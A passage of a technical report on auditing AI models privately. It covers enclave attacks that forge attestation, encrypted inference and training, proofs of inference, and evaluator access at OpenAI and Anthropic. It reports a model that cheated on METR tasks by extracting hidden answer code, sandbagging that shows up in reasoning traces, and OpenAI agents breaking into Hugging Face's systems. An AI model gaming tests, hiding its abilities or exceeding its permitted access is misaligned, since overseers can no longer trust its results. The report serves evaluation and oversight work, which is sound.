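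| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Physical, plus control of the kernel | Intel's certification key for the machine; signing keys from a program in an AMD enclave | Passed without protection |
| BadFuse | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan processors | No special equipment | Control of the host's software and firmware | Root secret behind AMD's attestation keys | Not attacked |

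A stolen attestation key lets an attacker sign a report describing software that isn't running. In the earlier toy example, the auditor expected a software record of 86. The attacker writes 86 in the report, adds the random number the auditor just supplied and their own public key, and signs it. The report passes every check, so the auditor encrypts the test questions and sends them to the attacker. The attacker can do this from any computer and may never have touched the machine the auditor believes is running the test.

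Chuang and colleagues showed that the same trick works for GPUs without breaking the GPU's own security. They took a genuine NVIDIA attestation from another computer, presented it as their own, and ran GPU workloads without enclave protection. A host that fooled an auditor this way could read every training example the auditor used to fine-tune a model.

TEE.fail recovers secrets from a running enclave by observing encrypted data as it moves. *Double Blind Evals* therefore goes too far in stating that a cloud company inspecting an enclave's memory could not read the data, although the claim is fair for an unplugged memory module. Asad and Grunseid also claim too much when they say that confidential computing keeps out people with physical access, which the chip makers don't promise.

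### A software attack in 2026

BadFuse targets Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP, and exposes a secret that AMD designed to remain secret even if attackers compromised older firmware. The attack does not require an interposer.

The chip makes its signing keys by repeatedly hashing a root secret, and older firmware receives a value that has been hashed more times than the one newer firmware receives. Hashes can't practically be reversed, so an attacker who breaks into old firmware shouldn't be able to work out the new key. Shen and Qin extracted the root secret, which is enough to compute the key for every version. An attacker could therefore make a Milan server with old, vulnerable firmware appear to have the latest update.

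Shen and Qin got in through a flaw that AMD had first disclosed in 2021, and AMD published a security notice about it in May 2026. AMD told them that the second stage of the attack, extracting the secret, needed no action because it depended on that flaw. This reply is unconvincing, because AMD's key system was meant to stop a flaw in old firmware from undermining trust in new firmware. An auditor can't tell a forged Milan report from a genuine one by its firmware version, so it would be best to refuse Milan processors.

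Shen and Qin mention two other recent attacks on AMD enclaves. Fabricked interferes with how the processor routes data internally as it starts up. StackWarp exploits a synchronisation fault between parts of the processor to corrupt or redirect a program. AMD has issued updates against both. An auditor can require those updates before releasing any data, because the attestation report includes version numbers.

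### Why the chip makers won't fix the physical attacks

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the attack does not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. It lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as the affected DDR5 platforms. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations because it also considers such attacks out of scope.

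A software update can't remove the underlying weakness. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change how existing processors encrypt memory by updating their microcode, the built-in instructions that control a chip. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers resisted these attacks because it encrypted the same data differently each time. Intel dropped this protection from the server versions when it expanded the encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

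*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, argues that the attacks confirm that chip makers were right to exclude physical access from their promises. This exclusion is reasonable for a bank that rents cloud servers, since the bank mainly fears hackers and other customers, and the cloud company guards the building. In an audit, the auditor may be trying to keep secrets from the company that guards the building. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain networks, which used enclaves specifically to avoid trusting the people who ran the servers.

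### Who hosts the machine

Physical attacks put different things at risk depending on who hosts the enclave:

| Host | Secrets at risk | Risk of a false result | Who has to trust the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test questions, training examples, grading code, adapter | The developer could test a weaker model behind a forged report | Auditor |
| Auditor | Weights, model design, any fine-tuned version without refusals | The auditor could misreport the findings even without an attack | Developer |
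| Neutral company | Both parties' secrets | The company or an intruder could forge the report | Both |

The developer has much more to lose from a compromised enclave than the auditor does. If a developer breaks into an enclave on its own premises, it learns the auditor's test questions, which may invalidate one audit. That is serious, but the auditor can write new questions, and sending the old ones through the developer's ordinary interface would have exposed them anyway. If an auditor or a burglar breaks into an enclave on the auditor's premises, the developer permanently loses control of the model. Because the attack equipment is so cheap, a developer has good reason to refuse to send its weights to an auditor's enclave.

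For most audits, a failure therefore does the least harm when the developer is the host. Google hosted the Gemini pilot itself, while Microsoft was a neutral host in the 2024 pilot. A neutral host has less reason to cheat than either party, but it holds both sets of secrets, so a thief gains more from bribing one of its technicians.

### How much the proposed defences help

A guarded data centre protects an enclave from interposers only if the enclave is inside it. An attacker with a stolen key can claim to be anywhere, so the auditor needs proof of which machine is running the test. Sakurai proposes that the data centre's operator sign a certificate for each processor's unique number, which the auditor compares with the number in the attestation report. A key stolen from a processor elsewhere would produce the wrong number, because the chip maker's certificate ties each key to its chip.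 The check adds only a few milliseconds.

Intel and AMD have their own versions of this idea, but Intel's covers only Intel processors and AMD's is mainly for cloud companies. The Proof of Cloud Alliance instead keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. Each addition requires a majority vote and evidence such as a visit by members. Any of these would strengthen an audit on a neutral host, but they would help much less when the developer is the host, because a certificate that the server belongs to the developer doesn't show what the developer does to it. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines.

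**Tamper-responding enclosures** are meant to protect against the host as well. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with an extra processor that checks and encrypts everything going in or out. If someone tries to open it, the enclosure wipes its secrets, including the key for signing reports. They designed the enclosure for agreements between rival states, and list private evaluations of AI models as one use. They expect that developing a very high standard of physical security will take several years.

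Until then, Petrie and colleagues suggest early versions with locks, tamper-evident seals, simple sensors and cameras. An auditor could use these now on a developer's server. Before the audit, both sides would open the machine, check the memory slots for interposers, record the processor's number and seal the case. Because an audit lasts days or weeks, the seals would have to withstand much less than those on a permanent installation. A key stolen from the processor before the inspection would still work, so the parties should first use a new processor or, where the manufacturer allows it, reset the machine's identity.

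**Short sessions** limit slow leaks because each restart changes the memory key and forces an observer to learn the ciphertexts again. But they don't help against a stolen attestation key, which an attacker can take months earlier and use in seconds. They are also poorly suited to fine-tuning. The 40 LoRA runs in the priced example would take more than 100 hours on one confidential GPU, and restarting the enclave between runs would mean repeating the attestation and reloading the model.

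**Hardware from two vendors** helps most with checking results. If an auditor runs the same test in an Intel enclave and an AMD enclave and compares the answers, someone who can forge only AMD reports can't falsify the result unnoticed. But running the test twice weakens secrecy, because breaking either enclave exposes everything. Splitting the secrets so that neither enclave holds enough to reveal them would avoid this, but it requires multi-party computation, which is much slower. Different vendors' hardware can also share a weakness. TEE.fail used the same interposer technique against Intel and AMD because both encrypt memory deterministically. Confidential GPU servers combine a processor from one company with a GPU from another, and breaking the processor's attestation was enough to defeat both.

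### What Google has trusted to an enclave

*Double Blind Evals*, which Google staff co-wrote, relies on the argument that only collusion between the cloud company and the chip maker could break an enclave. It doesn't discuss memory-bus attacks. TEE.fail contradicts that argument because the researchers extracted Intel's key without Intel's help.

In the pilot, the Gemini weights stayed in Google's own cloud, so anyone attaching an interposer would first have had to get past Google's security. The pilot therefore shows that Google was willing to let an auditor's secret prompts reach its weights inside an enclave, but not that Google would trust an enclave to protect those weights at a site it doesn't control.

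## Encrypted computation for transformer inference and training

Attacks on enclaves succeed because an enclave has to work with readable data somewhere inside the chip. With encrypted computation, the owner of a machine can inspect every part of it and still see only ciphertexts or random-looking numbers, so a developer could run an auditor's test on its own servers without being able to read the questions. However, encrypted computation typically takes at least a thousand times as long as ordinary computation, whereas an enclave slows a model by 1% to about 40%.

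### Adding and multiplying shares

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) usually starts by splitting each secret number into random-looking shares. Suppose the arithmetic keeps only the last two digits, so 102 counts as 2. The auditor has a secret input, *x* = 2, and the developer has a secret weight, *w* = 3. The auditor splits 2 into 37 and 65, which add up to 102, and gives 65 to the developer. The developer splits 3 into 81 and 22 and gives 81 to the auditor.

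To add the secrets, each party adds its own shares. The auditor gets 37 + 81 = 118, which counts as 18, and the developer gets 65 + 22 = 87. Together these make 105, which counts as 5.

Multiplication is harder because each party would need to multiply its shares by the other's. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and their product, *c*. Each party receives shares of all three without learning the numbers themselves:

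| | *x* = 2 | *w* = 3 | *a* = 7 | *b* = 4 | *c* = 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's share | 37 | 81 | 50 | 90 | 11 |
| Developer's share | 65 | 22 | 57 | 14 | 17 |

1. The parties subtract shares and reveal the results, which gives *d* = *x* − *a* = −5, or 95, and *e* = *w* − *b* = −1, or 99. Since *a* and *b* are random, *d* tells the developer nothing about *x*, and *e* tells the auditor nothing about *w*.
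2. Each party calculates its share of *xw* = *c* + *db* + *ea* + *de*, with only the auditor adding *de*. The auditor gets 11 + 95 × 90 + 99 × 50 + 95 × 99, or 16. The developer gets 17 + 95 × 14 + 99 × 57, or 90.
3. The shares add up to 106, which counts as 6.

Multiplication therefore uses up a triple and requires the parties to exchange messages. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026), a review of 62 systems, explains that the parties can prepare triples in advance, so that a whole matrix product needs only one round of messages.

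### Computing on ciphertexts

With homomorphic encryption (HE), one party does all the calculation on data that another party encrypted. In a toy version, the auditor's secret key is 1001. To encrypt a digit, the auditor adds some noise (a small multiple of ten) and a multiple of the key:

- 2 becomes 5 × 1001 + 10 + 2 = 5017
- 3 becomes 8 × 1001 + 20 + 3 = 8031

The auditor decrypts a ciphertext by dividing it by 1001 and taking the last digit of the remainder. The developer can add or multiply the two ciphertexts without the key. Their sum, 13,048, leaves a remainder of 35, which decrypts to 5. Their product, 40,291,527, leaves a remainder of 276, which decrypts to 6.

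The noise grows with each operation, much faster with multiplication than with addition. The original ciphertexts had remainders of 12 and 23, and their product has a remainder of 276. If the developer multiplied by 5017 again, the remainder should be 3312, but that is larger than the key, 1001. Dividing by 1001 therefore leaves 309, which decrypts to 9 instead of the correct last digit, 2.

Bootstrapping turns a ciphertext that can support no further computation into a fresh one with the same contents. The developer runs the decryption procedure in encrypted form, using an encrypted copy of the auditor's key, so the contents stay hidden. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reduced the time for one bootstrap to 7.5 milliseconds, but a large model needs many of them.

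Most systems for language models use a scheme called CKKS. It packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and can add them, multiply them or rotate their positions. Its results are approximate, which suits neural networks.

### Who could see what in an audit

Homomorphic encryption (HE) fits an audit well because the weights can stay unencrypted on the developer's machines. The auditor sends encrypted prompts, and the developer returns encrypted answers that only the auditor can decrypt. The auditor must also supply keys for operations such as rotation, which typically total 10 to 50 GB according to Jayashankar and colleagues. They point out that HE doesn't verify that the server computed correctly, so a dishonest developer could still run a weaker model. HE also doesn't prevent an auditor from learning about the weights from the answers.

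Some MPC systems also keep the weights secret by splitting them into shares held by the parties. An auditor's share would be useless by itself, so giving it to the auditor is not weight transfer in the usual sense. If only the developer and the auditor hold shares, the weights are safe as long as the developer keeps its own share private.

Adding a third party speeds up the computation but creates a risk of collusion. Suppose an outside company supplied the Beaver triple and secretly told the auditor that *b* was 4. The auditor already knows that *e* is 99, so it could add 4 to get 103, which reveals the weight, 3. A three-party system such as *PUMA* (2023) similarly relies on its participants not pooling their shares. A developer that refuses to send its weights to an auditor's enclave may be just as reluctant to distribute shares among outside companies, because it could not detect collusion.

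Das and colleagues found that 49 of the 62 systems protect both the input and the model. However, 55 assume that participants follow the protocol, though they may try to learn from what they see. Only four defend against a participant who breaks the protocol.

### Why softmax is harder than a matrix product

Matrix products consist of additions and multiplications, which both MPC and HE support directly. Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, need three other kinds of step. Softmax takes exponentials and divides each by their sum, as the last layer of the miniature enzyme model did. GELU, a function applied between matrix products, follows a curve with no simple formula. Normalisation divides by a square root.

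In MPC, these steps require many rounds of messages. Softmax normally begins by finding the largest input, so that the exponentials don't become too big, but a party can't tell from its shares which of two numbers is larger. *SecFormer* (2024) identifies this search for the maximum as the biggest obstacle in softmax.

*MPCFormer* (2022) measured how much secure multi-party computation (MPC) slows BERT-base, a small language model with about 110 million weights. Processing 512 tokens took 59 seconds with MPC and less than one second without it. Softmax accounted for 34.1 seconds and 50.3 GB of messages, and GELU for 9.6 seconds and 14.8 GB. Together they took 74% of the time.

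One remedy is to replace the functions that are slow to compute under encryption. *MPCFormer* substitutes 0.125*x*² + 0.25*x* + 0.5 for GELU. When *x* is −4, this gives 1.5, while GELU gives almost 0, so the model needs retraining to work with the substitute. *LLMs Can Understand Encrypted Prompt* (2023) reports that replacing both softmax and GELU made a layer three times as fast and cut communication by 80%. But an auditor wants to test the developer's model, and a version retrained with different functions might have different capabilities.

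PUMA and some later systems stay closer to the original GELU function. According to *A Survey on Private Transformer Inference* (2024), they use a polynomial only for the middle of the curve, because GELU is almost straight at both ends.

HE cannot compare or divide directly, so it also relies on polynomials. Division is especially slow because an accurate result over a wide range takes many multiplications in a row, which use up the ciphertext's noise budget. In *ROSETTA*, Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that softmax over 1,024 numbers took 44.1 seconds in CKKS. They cut this to 22.2 seconds by moving only the division to TFHE, a scheme that can look up results in a table.

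Yu and colleagues also report that these functions take over 70% of the time when a model generates text one token at a time, a process that leaves much of each ciphertext empty. The imbalance is smaller when HE processes a whole prompt at once. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one layer took 11.1 seconds, about half of which went to the stages built around the large weight matrices.

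### From Iron to today's fastest systems

Iron (2022) used homomorphic encryption for matrix products and secure multi-party computation for everything else, on models of up to 340 million parameters. BOLT (2024) made both parts more efficient for BERT-sized models. PUMA had already reached 7 billion parameters with three-party secret sharing, and BumbleBee (2025) ran models of that size with only two parties. SIGMA (2024) reached 13 billion. Das and colleagues found no larger system since, except designs that encrypt only part of the computation or use only part of the model for each token.

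| System | Participants | Time per token, 7–13 billion parameters | Data sent per token | Projection for 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two parties and a dealer, with GPUs | 23–38 seconds | 12–19 GB | 115 seconds, 58 GB |
| PUMA | Three parties | 164 seconds | 2.1 GB | 27 minutes, 21 GB |
| BumbleBee | Two parties, with CPUs | 832 seconds | 5.6 GB | 2.3 hours, 18 GB |

The published times and the projections come from Das and colleagues. SIGMA's figures leave out the preparation step, when the dealer sends 255 to 419 GB of key material for each query. For a model with 70 billion parameters, Das and colleagues project 1.4 TB, which would take about 20 minutes to send over a fast local network. They also warn against ranking systems by such figures. Only one of the 1,891 possible pairs in their review allowed a direct comparison.

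NEXUS (2025) removed the back-and-forth by using HE alone. Since then, HE systems have become much faster:

| System | Model | Encrypted input | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEXUS | Llama 3 8B | 8 tokens | 52 seconds per token in batches of 32, about 28 minutes for a single query | Four A100s |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 128 tokens | 366 seconds for the prompt | One H100 |
| Park and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Last 128 of 4,096 tokens | 85 seconds for the prompt, then 33 seconds per token | Eight RTX 4090s |
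| You and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 128 tokens | 21.6 seconds for the prompt | Eight RTX PRO 6000s |

*Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) leaves the harmless part of a long prompt unencrypted. An auditor could likewise leave general instructions unencrypted and encrypt only the dangerous question. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automatically divides the work among GPUs. Its time of 21.6 seconds is close to the 20 seconds reported for Sylph, a later version of Park and colleagues' system. For generating text with Llama 3 8B, *Cachemir* (2026) reports 1.61 minutes per token, and Yu and colleagues' method is 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast.

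The loss of accuracy is small in published tests. *MOAI* (2026) found a negligible effect on standard language tests with Llama 3 8B, though it estimated the running time by adding up measurements of separate components. In a test by You and colleagues, the error in the model's final activations was 0.035%. Fan and colleagues found that polynomial approximations raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 12.67 to 12.79, but they left a placeholder instead of reporting the fully encrypted model's perplexity.

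These results may be too optimistic for an audit. A polynomial is accurate only within the range its designers chose, and can be very inaccurate outside it. Fan and colleagues set their ranges using ordinary text, with a safety margin, and acknowledge that some inputs may still fall outside them. An unusual prompt from a gradient search, or strong activation steering, could push the activations out of range. An error caused by the encryption would then look like a failure of the model. An auditor could check for this by running harmless prompts of the same kind with and without encryption.

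Steering and linear probes would add little to the running time, because they need only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, which are fast under HE. The auditor could even encrypt the probe. But the developer then couldn't tell whether the auditor was measuring a concept or copying out the activations one by one, so it would have to limit the number of readings.

### Training on encrypted examples

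LoRA suits HE because the frozen weights can stay unencrypted on the developer's machine, and only the adapter depends on the auditor's secret examples. *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (2024) describes encrypted LoRA training on six standard language tasks. Accuracy was only slightly below ordinary full fine-tuning, but the method replaces softmax with a Gaussian kernel. The paper also omits two larger tasks because of limited computing power.

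In *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*, Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter for a Llama model with about 1 billion weights, dividing the work between a server and the owner of the data (the client). According to Zama's *Concrete ML v1.8*, the server runs the linear layers on encrypted data, and the client does the gradient descent. The client can also compute the functions that are difficult under encryption, using unencrypted numbers, so the server doesn't have to.

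This arrangement would let the client work out a closed model's weights, because the client knows the input to each linear layer and decrypts the output. For a matrix with 8,192 columns, the activations of about 8,192 tokens, or roughly sixteen demonstrations of 500 tokens each, would provide enough equations. Frery and colleagues designed the protocol for open models, where exposing the weights doesn't matter. To protect a closed model, the server would have to do the whole computation under encryption, or the two sides would have to use MPC for the steps between the linear layers.

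The cost of a fully encrypted elicitation run can be roughly estimated from inference, using these assumptions:

- The model has 8 billion weights and runs on eight GPUs.
- A forward pass takes 21.6 seconds for 128 tokens, as You and colleagues measured, and four times as long for 500 tokens.
- With LoRA, the backward pass takes as long as the forward pass. Training on one 500-token example therefore takes 173 seconds.
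- Generating text takes 33 seconds per token, as in Park and colleagues' system.

| Part of the audit | Time on eight GPUs |
|---|---|
| Answering 1,000 multiple-choice questions of up to 128 tokens | 6 hours |
| LoRA on 4 demonstrations, ten times each | 2 hours |
| LoRA on 512 demonstrations, once each | 25 hours |
| The same 512-demonstration run with 40 different settings | 41 days |
| Writing 100 transcripts of 5,000 tokens | 191 days |
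| Generating 320,000 reinforcement learning attempts of 5,000 tokens | About 1,700 years |

The runs in the first three rows take surprisingly little compute. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered most of a locked model's performance on long-answer tasks with a few demonstrations, so an encrypted run of that size could be informative if the final test used short answers. Anything that requires the model to write at length is infeasible under encryption. An enclave could generate the same reinforcement learning attempts in 733 GPU-hours, according to the earlier estimate, with a model almost nine times as large.

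The training estimates are probably too low. The server would have to store encrypted activations for the backward pass and approximate the derivatives of softmax and the other functions with polynomials. Adam also needs a division and a square root for every adapter parameter. If time grew in proportion to the number of weights, one training pass over 512 demonstrations would take nine days for a model with 70 billion weights and more than four months for one with a trillion.

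### Proving which model gave the answer

Neither HE nor the usual kind of MPC prevents a developer from substituting a weaker model. Zero-knowledge proofs can, because they allow a developer to prove how it produced a result without revealing the weights:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, which works like a hash of all the weights.
2. It runs the model on a prompt and gives the auditor the answer.
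3. It constructs a proof that weights matching the commitment produce that answer from that prompt.
4. The auditor checks the proof without seeing the weights.

*NanoZK* (2026) divides the proof by layer. The developer publishes a hash of the activations between consecutive layers, so the auditor can confirm that each layer's output is the next layer's input. Different machines can then prove different layers at the same time.

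Proofs of inference take much longer to construct than to check. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on Llama 2 7B. Constructing a proof took 388 seconds, and checking it took 2.4 seconds. Proving times vary widely between systems, and *DiFR* (2025) cites another system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a Llama model of the same size. For a 13-billion-parameter model, *DiFR* cites 803 seconds to prove each forward pass with zkLLM, or about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer. The paper adds 23 days for making commitments, which is probably an overestimate because the developer needs to commit to unchanged weights only once.

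*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also proposes a faster method that checks a sample of the calculation. The developer commits to a record of the whole run in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the activations and weights along a path through the network, which the auditor can check in about 12 milliseconds. Each check reveals some of the weights to the auditor, so the developer would have to limit the number of checks.

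Similar methods could help an auditor who worries that a remote host skipped some of the training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a proof of training for language models. On a 512-token test, constructing the proof took 16 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. For four models with just over a billion parameters, softmax took up 56% to 64% of that time.

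A zero-knowledge proof can confirm that a particular model failed a test, but it doesn't elicit capabilities, so it can't confirm that the model would still fail with a better prompt or after fine-tuning. The developer also has to see the auditor's prompts to construct the proof.

An auditor could limit the computation and the exposure by asking, after the test, for proofs of a random sample of the answers. As with the spot checks on blocks of a training run, 60 proofs would probably be enough to catch a developer who had falsified 5% of the answers. Constructing them with zkLLM would take about six and a half hours for one-token answers from Llama 2 7B. To confirm that customers get the same model, the auditor could also request proofs for a few answers from the public interface and check them against the same commitment.

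## The access developers have given outside evaluators

Most outside evaluators of closed models have sent prompts through the developer's programming interface, without enclaves or encryption. Sometimes they test a special version of the model. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to let evaluators work inside their offices. The weights stay with the developer either way, so what evaluators can learn depends on the methods the developer permits.

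### From GPT-4 to the government institutes

In 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude by prompting them. OpenAI stated in its GPT-4 documentation that the testers could not fine-tune the model. METR later said that it did its early work with developers under nondisclosure agreements and without the access needed for a proper evaluation.

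OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that since GPT-4 the company has let outsiders test early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during its development. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reported that outside assessors of o3 received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. But according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), evaluators until recently often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, tested o1 for this, and METR tested the same model's autonomy, according to OpenAI's account in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

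By the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI was giving some outsiders considerably more access than the public had. Organisations testing biological and cyber risks used versions with and without safety measures. OpenAI also invited subject experts to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model. Other evaluators could read the model's reasoning traces, also called its chain of thought, the text it writes before it replies. OpenAI says this helped them find sandbagging that might not have been visible otherwise. However, reasoning traces are still text that the model outputs, and a model could underperform without writing anything about it.

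OpenAI agreed not to retain test data "where needed", which gives secret questions some protection, but the evaluator has to trust OpenAI to keep that promise. The Gemini pilot used an enclave to reduce the need for that trust.

Government institutes began testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2024 under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) presents ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, as the main American example. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got early access to the system, learned how its parts fit together, and later attacked the released version. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got more access to the models themselves than CAISI did. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that OpenAI gave AISI model variants with some protections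 lifted, internal policy documents, and the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse.

Anthropic described similar cooperation in September 2025. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), government researchers received Anthropic's systems at several stages of development, non-public configurations, and internal security information. They also worked with early safeguards and data from the classifiers that screen requests. None of these accounts mentions token probabilities, activations or fine-tuning.

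### METR's terms for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June 2026, describes the terms of METR's access unusually explicitly. METR could query the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version and read the model's raw reasoning. The evaluation doesn't define "railfree", but the word suggests a version without some of the public version's safeguards. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its software for running the model as a coding agent, and answered a questionnaire about risks inside the company.

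All of the model access was black-box and went through a programming interface, even with the "railfree" version. METR's list doesn't include token probabilities, activations or fine-tuning.

METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol made this difficult by cheating more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

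| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40) |
| Discard them | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it based this partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

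A model that cheats on a task hasn't shown whether it could have solved the task honestly, so METR didn't know how far its tests understated the model's abilities. Fine-tuning might have helped. If METR had been able to train the model on a few honest solutions to similar problems, it could have repeated the tests and seen how many the model solved without cheating. METR would still have had to check the solutions, because the training might also have taught the model to cheat less visibly.

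METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. The informal understanding was that these teams would check only for confidential material, and METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone in response to their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

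*Strengthening our safety ecosystem* quotes OpenAI's contracts with outside evaluators. One clause makes the outputs of unreleased models confidential and requires evaluators to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. Another makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator bound by it would need permission to describe the access it had received. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and it says that payment never depends on the results.

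### Documents, staff and a few days on site

An evaluator can also examine the developer instead of the model. In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to review its report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR received the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review, and answers from Anthropic in writing and in interviews with key employees. For a later review, described in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk*, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. This kind of access lets a reviewer find gaps in the developer's reasoning, but not run experiments to fill them.

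METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that covered the use of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, all four companies let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which of their non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but they had no editorial control over the report itself. METR says the companies did not redact anything important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

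Evaluators' visits in 2026 were short. METR lists a three-week exercise by one of its staff on Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, and another at OpenAI by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI. They initially had two days on site and ended up with six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They still didn't have time to read all the records themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

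### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer and have access to its internal systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the companies pledged employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment.

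Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, after negotiations over trade secrets. Reuters reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The company compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks.

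METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing:

| Level | Access | Publication | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Narrow investigations | Requires Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None |
| Highest | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle level | METR |

At the upper two levels, evaluators can publicly challenge a redaction. METR can do so without revealing the withheld information, and Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. These terms are much stronger than the informal understanding METR relied on for GPT-5.6 Sol.

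SecureBio, at the lowest level, is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, on model evaluations and adversarial testing, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

The accounts differ on whether METR can see the architecture of Anthropic's models, which matters a great deal for white-box testing. Reuters says that model architecture, customer data and legally privileged information are off limits to METR. An earlier version of the story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, says Anthropic may redact certain details of the architecture from publications, as does UA.News. If METR can see the architecture but not publish it, the rule needn't stop METR from reading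 activations at any layer. If METR can't see it, Anthropic would have to restrict METR's tools to selected layers.

It is also unclear whether employee-level access includes fine-tuning. The published accounts describe tools and systems in general terms and do not mention fine-tuning or activations. Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 for its own dangerous-capability tests in 2024, so evaluators with the same access as its risk teams might reasonably expect to be able to fine-tune newer models.

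### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations. Each has its own terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected public and unreleased models, and checkpoints from training |
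| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sampling from checkpoints of that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with raw reasoning, at least one of them used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to monitor and debug them | Analysis of model internals |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says their access will include relevant code and datasets, and the results of reinforcement learning runs, with rewards and any available reasoning traces. OpenAI limits the access to agreed claims, models and periods. It may withhold information for security, to protect intellectual property or because providing it isn't technically feasible, but not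 merely because it is unfavourable.

Apollo can speak to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, and can suggest others. It can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to the announcement that the blog thezvi quotes. Apollo can also describe the conditions of its work publicly, which is clearly better than a contract that keeps its own terms secret.

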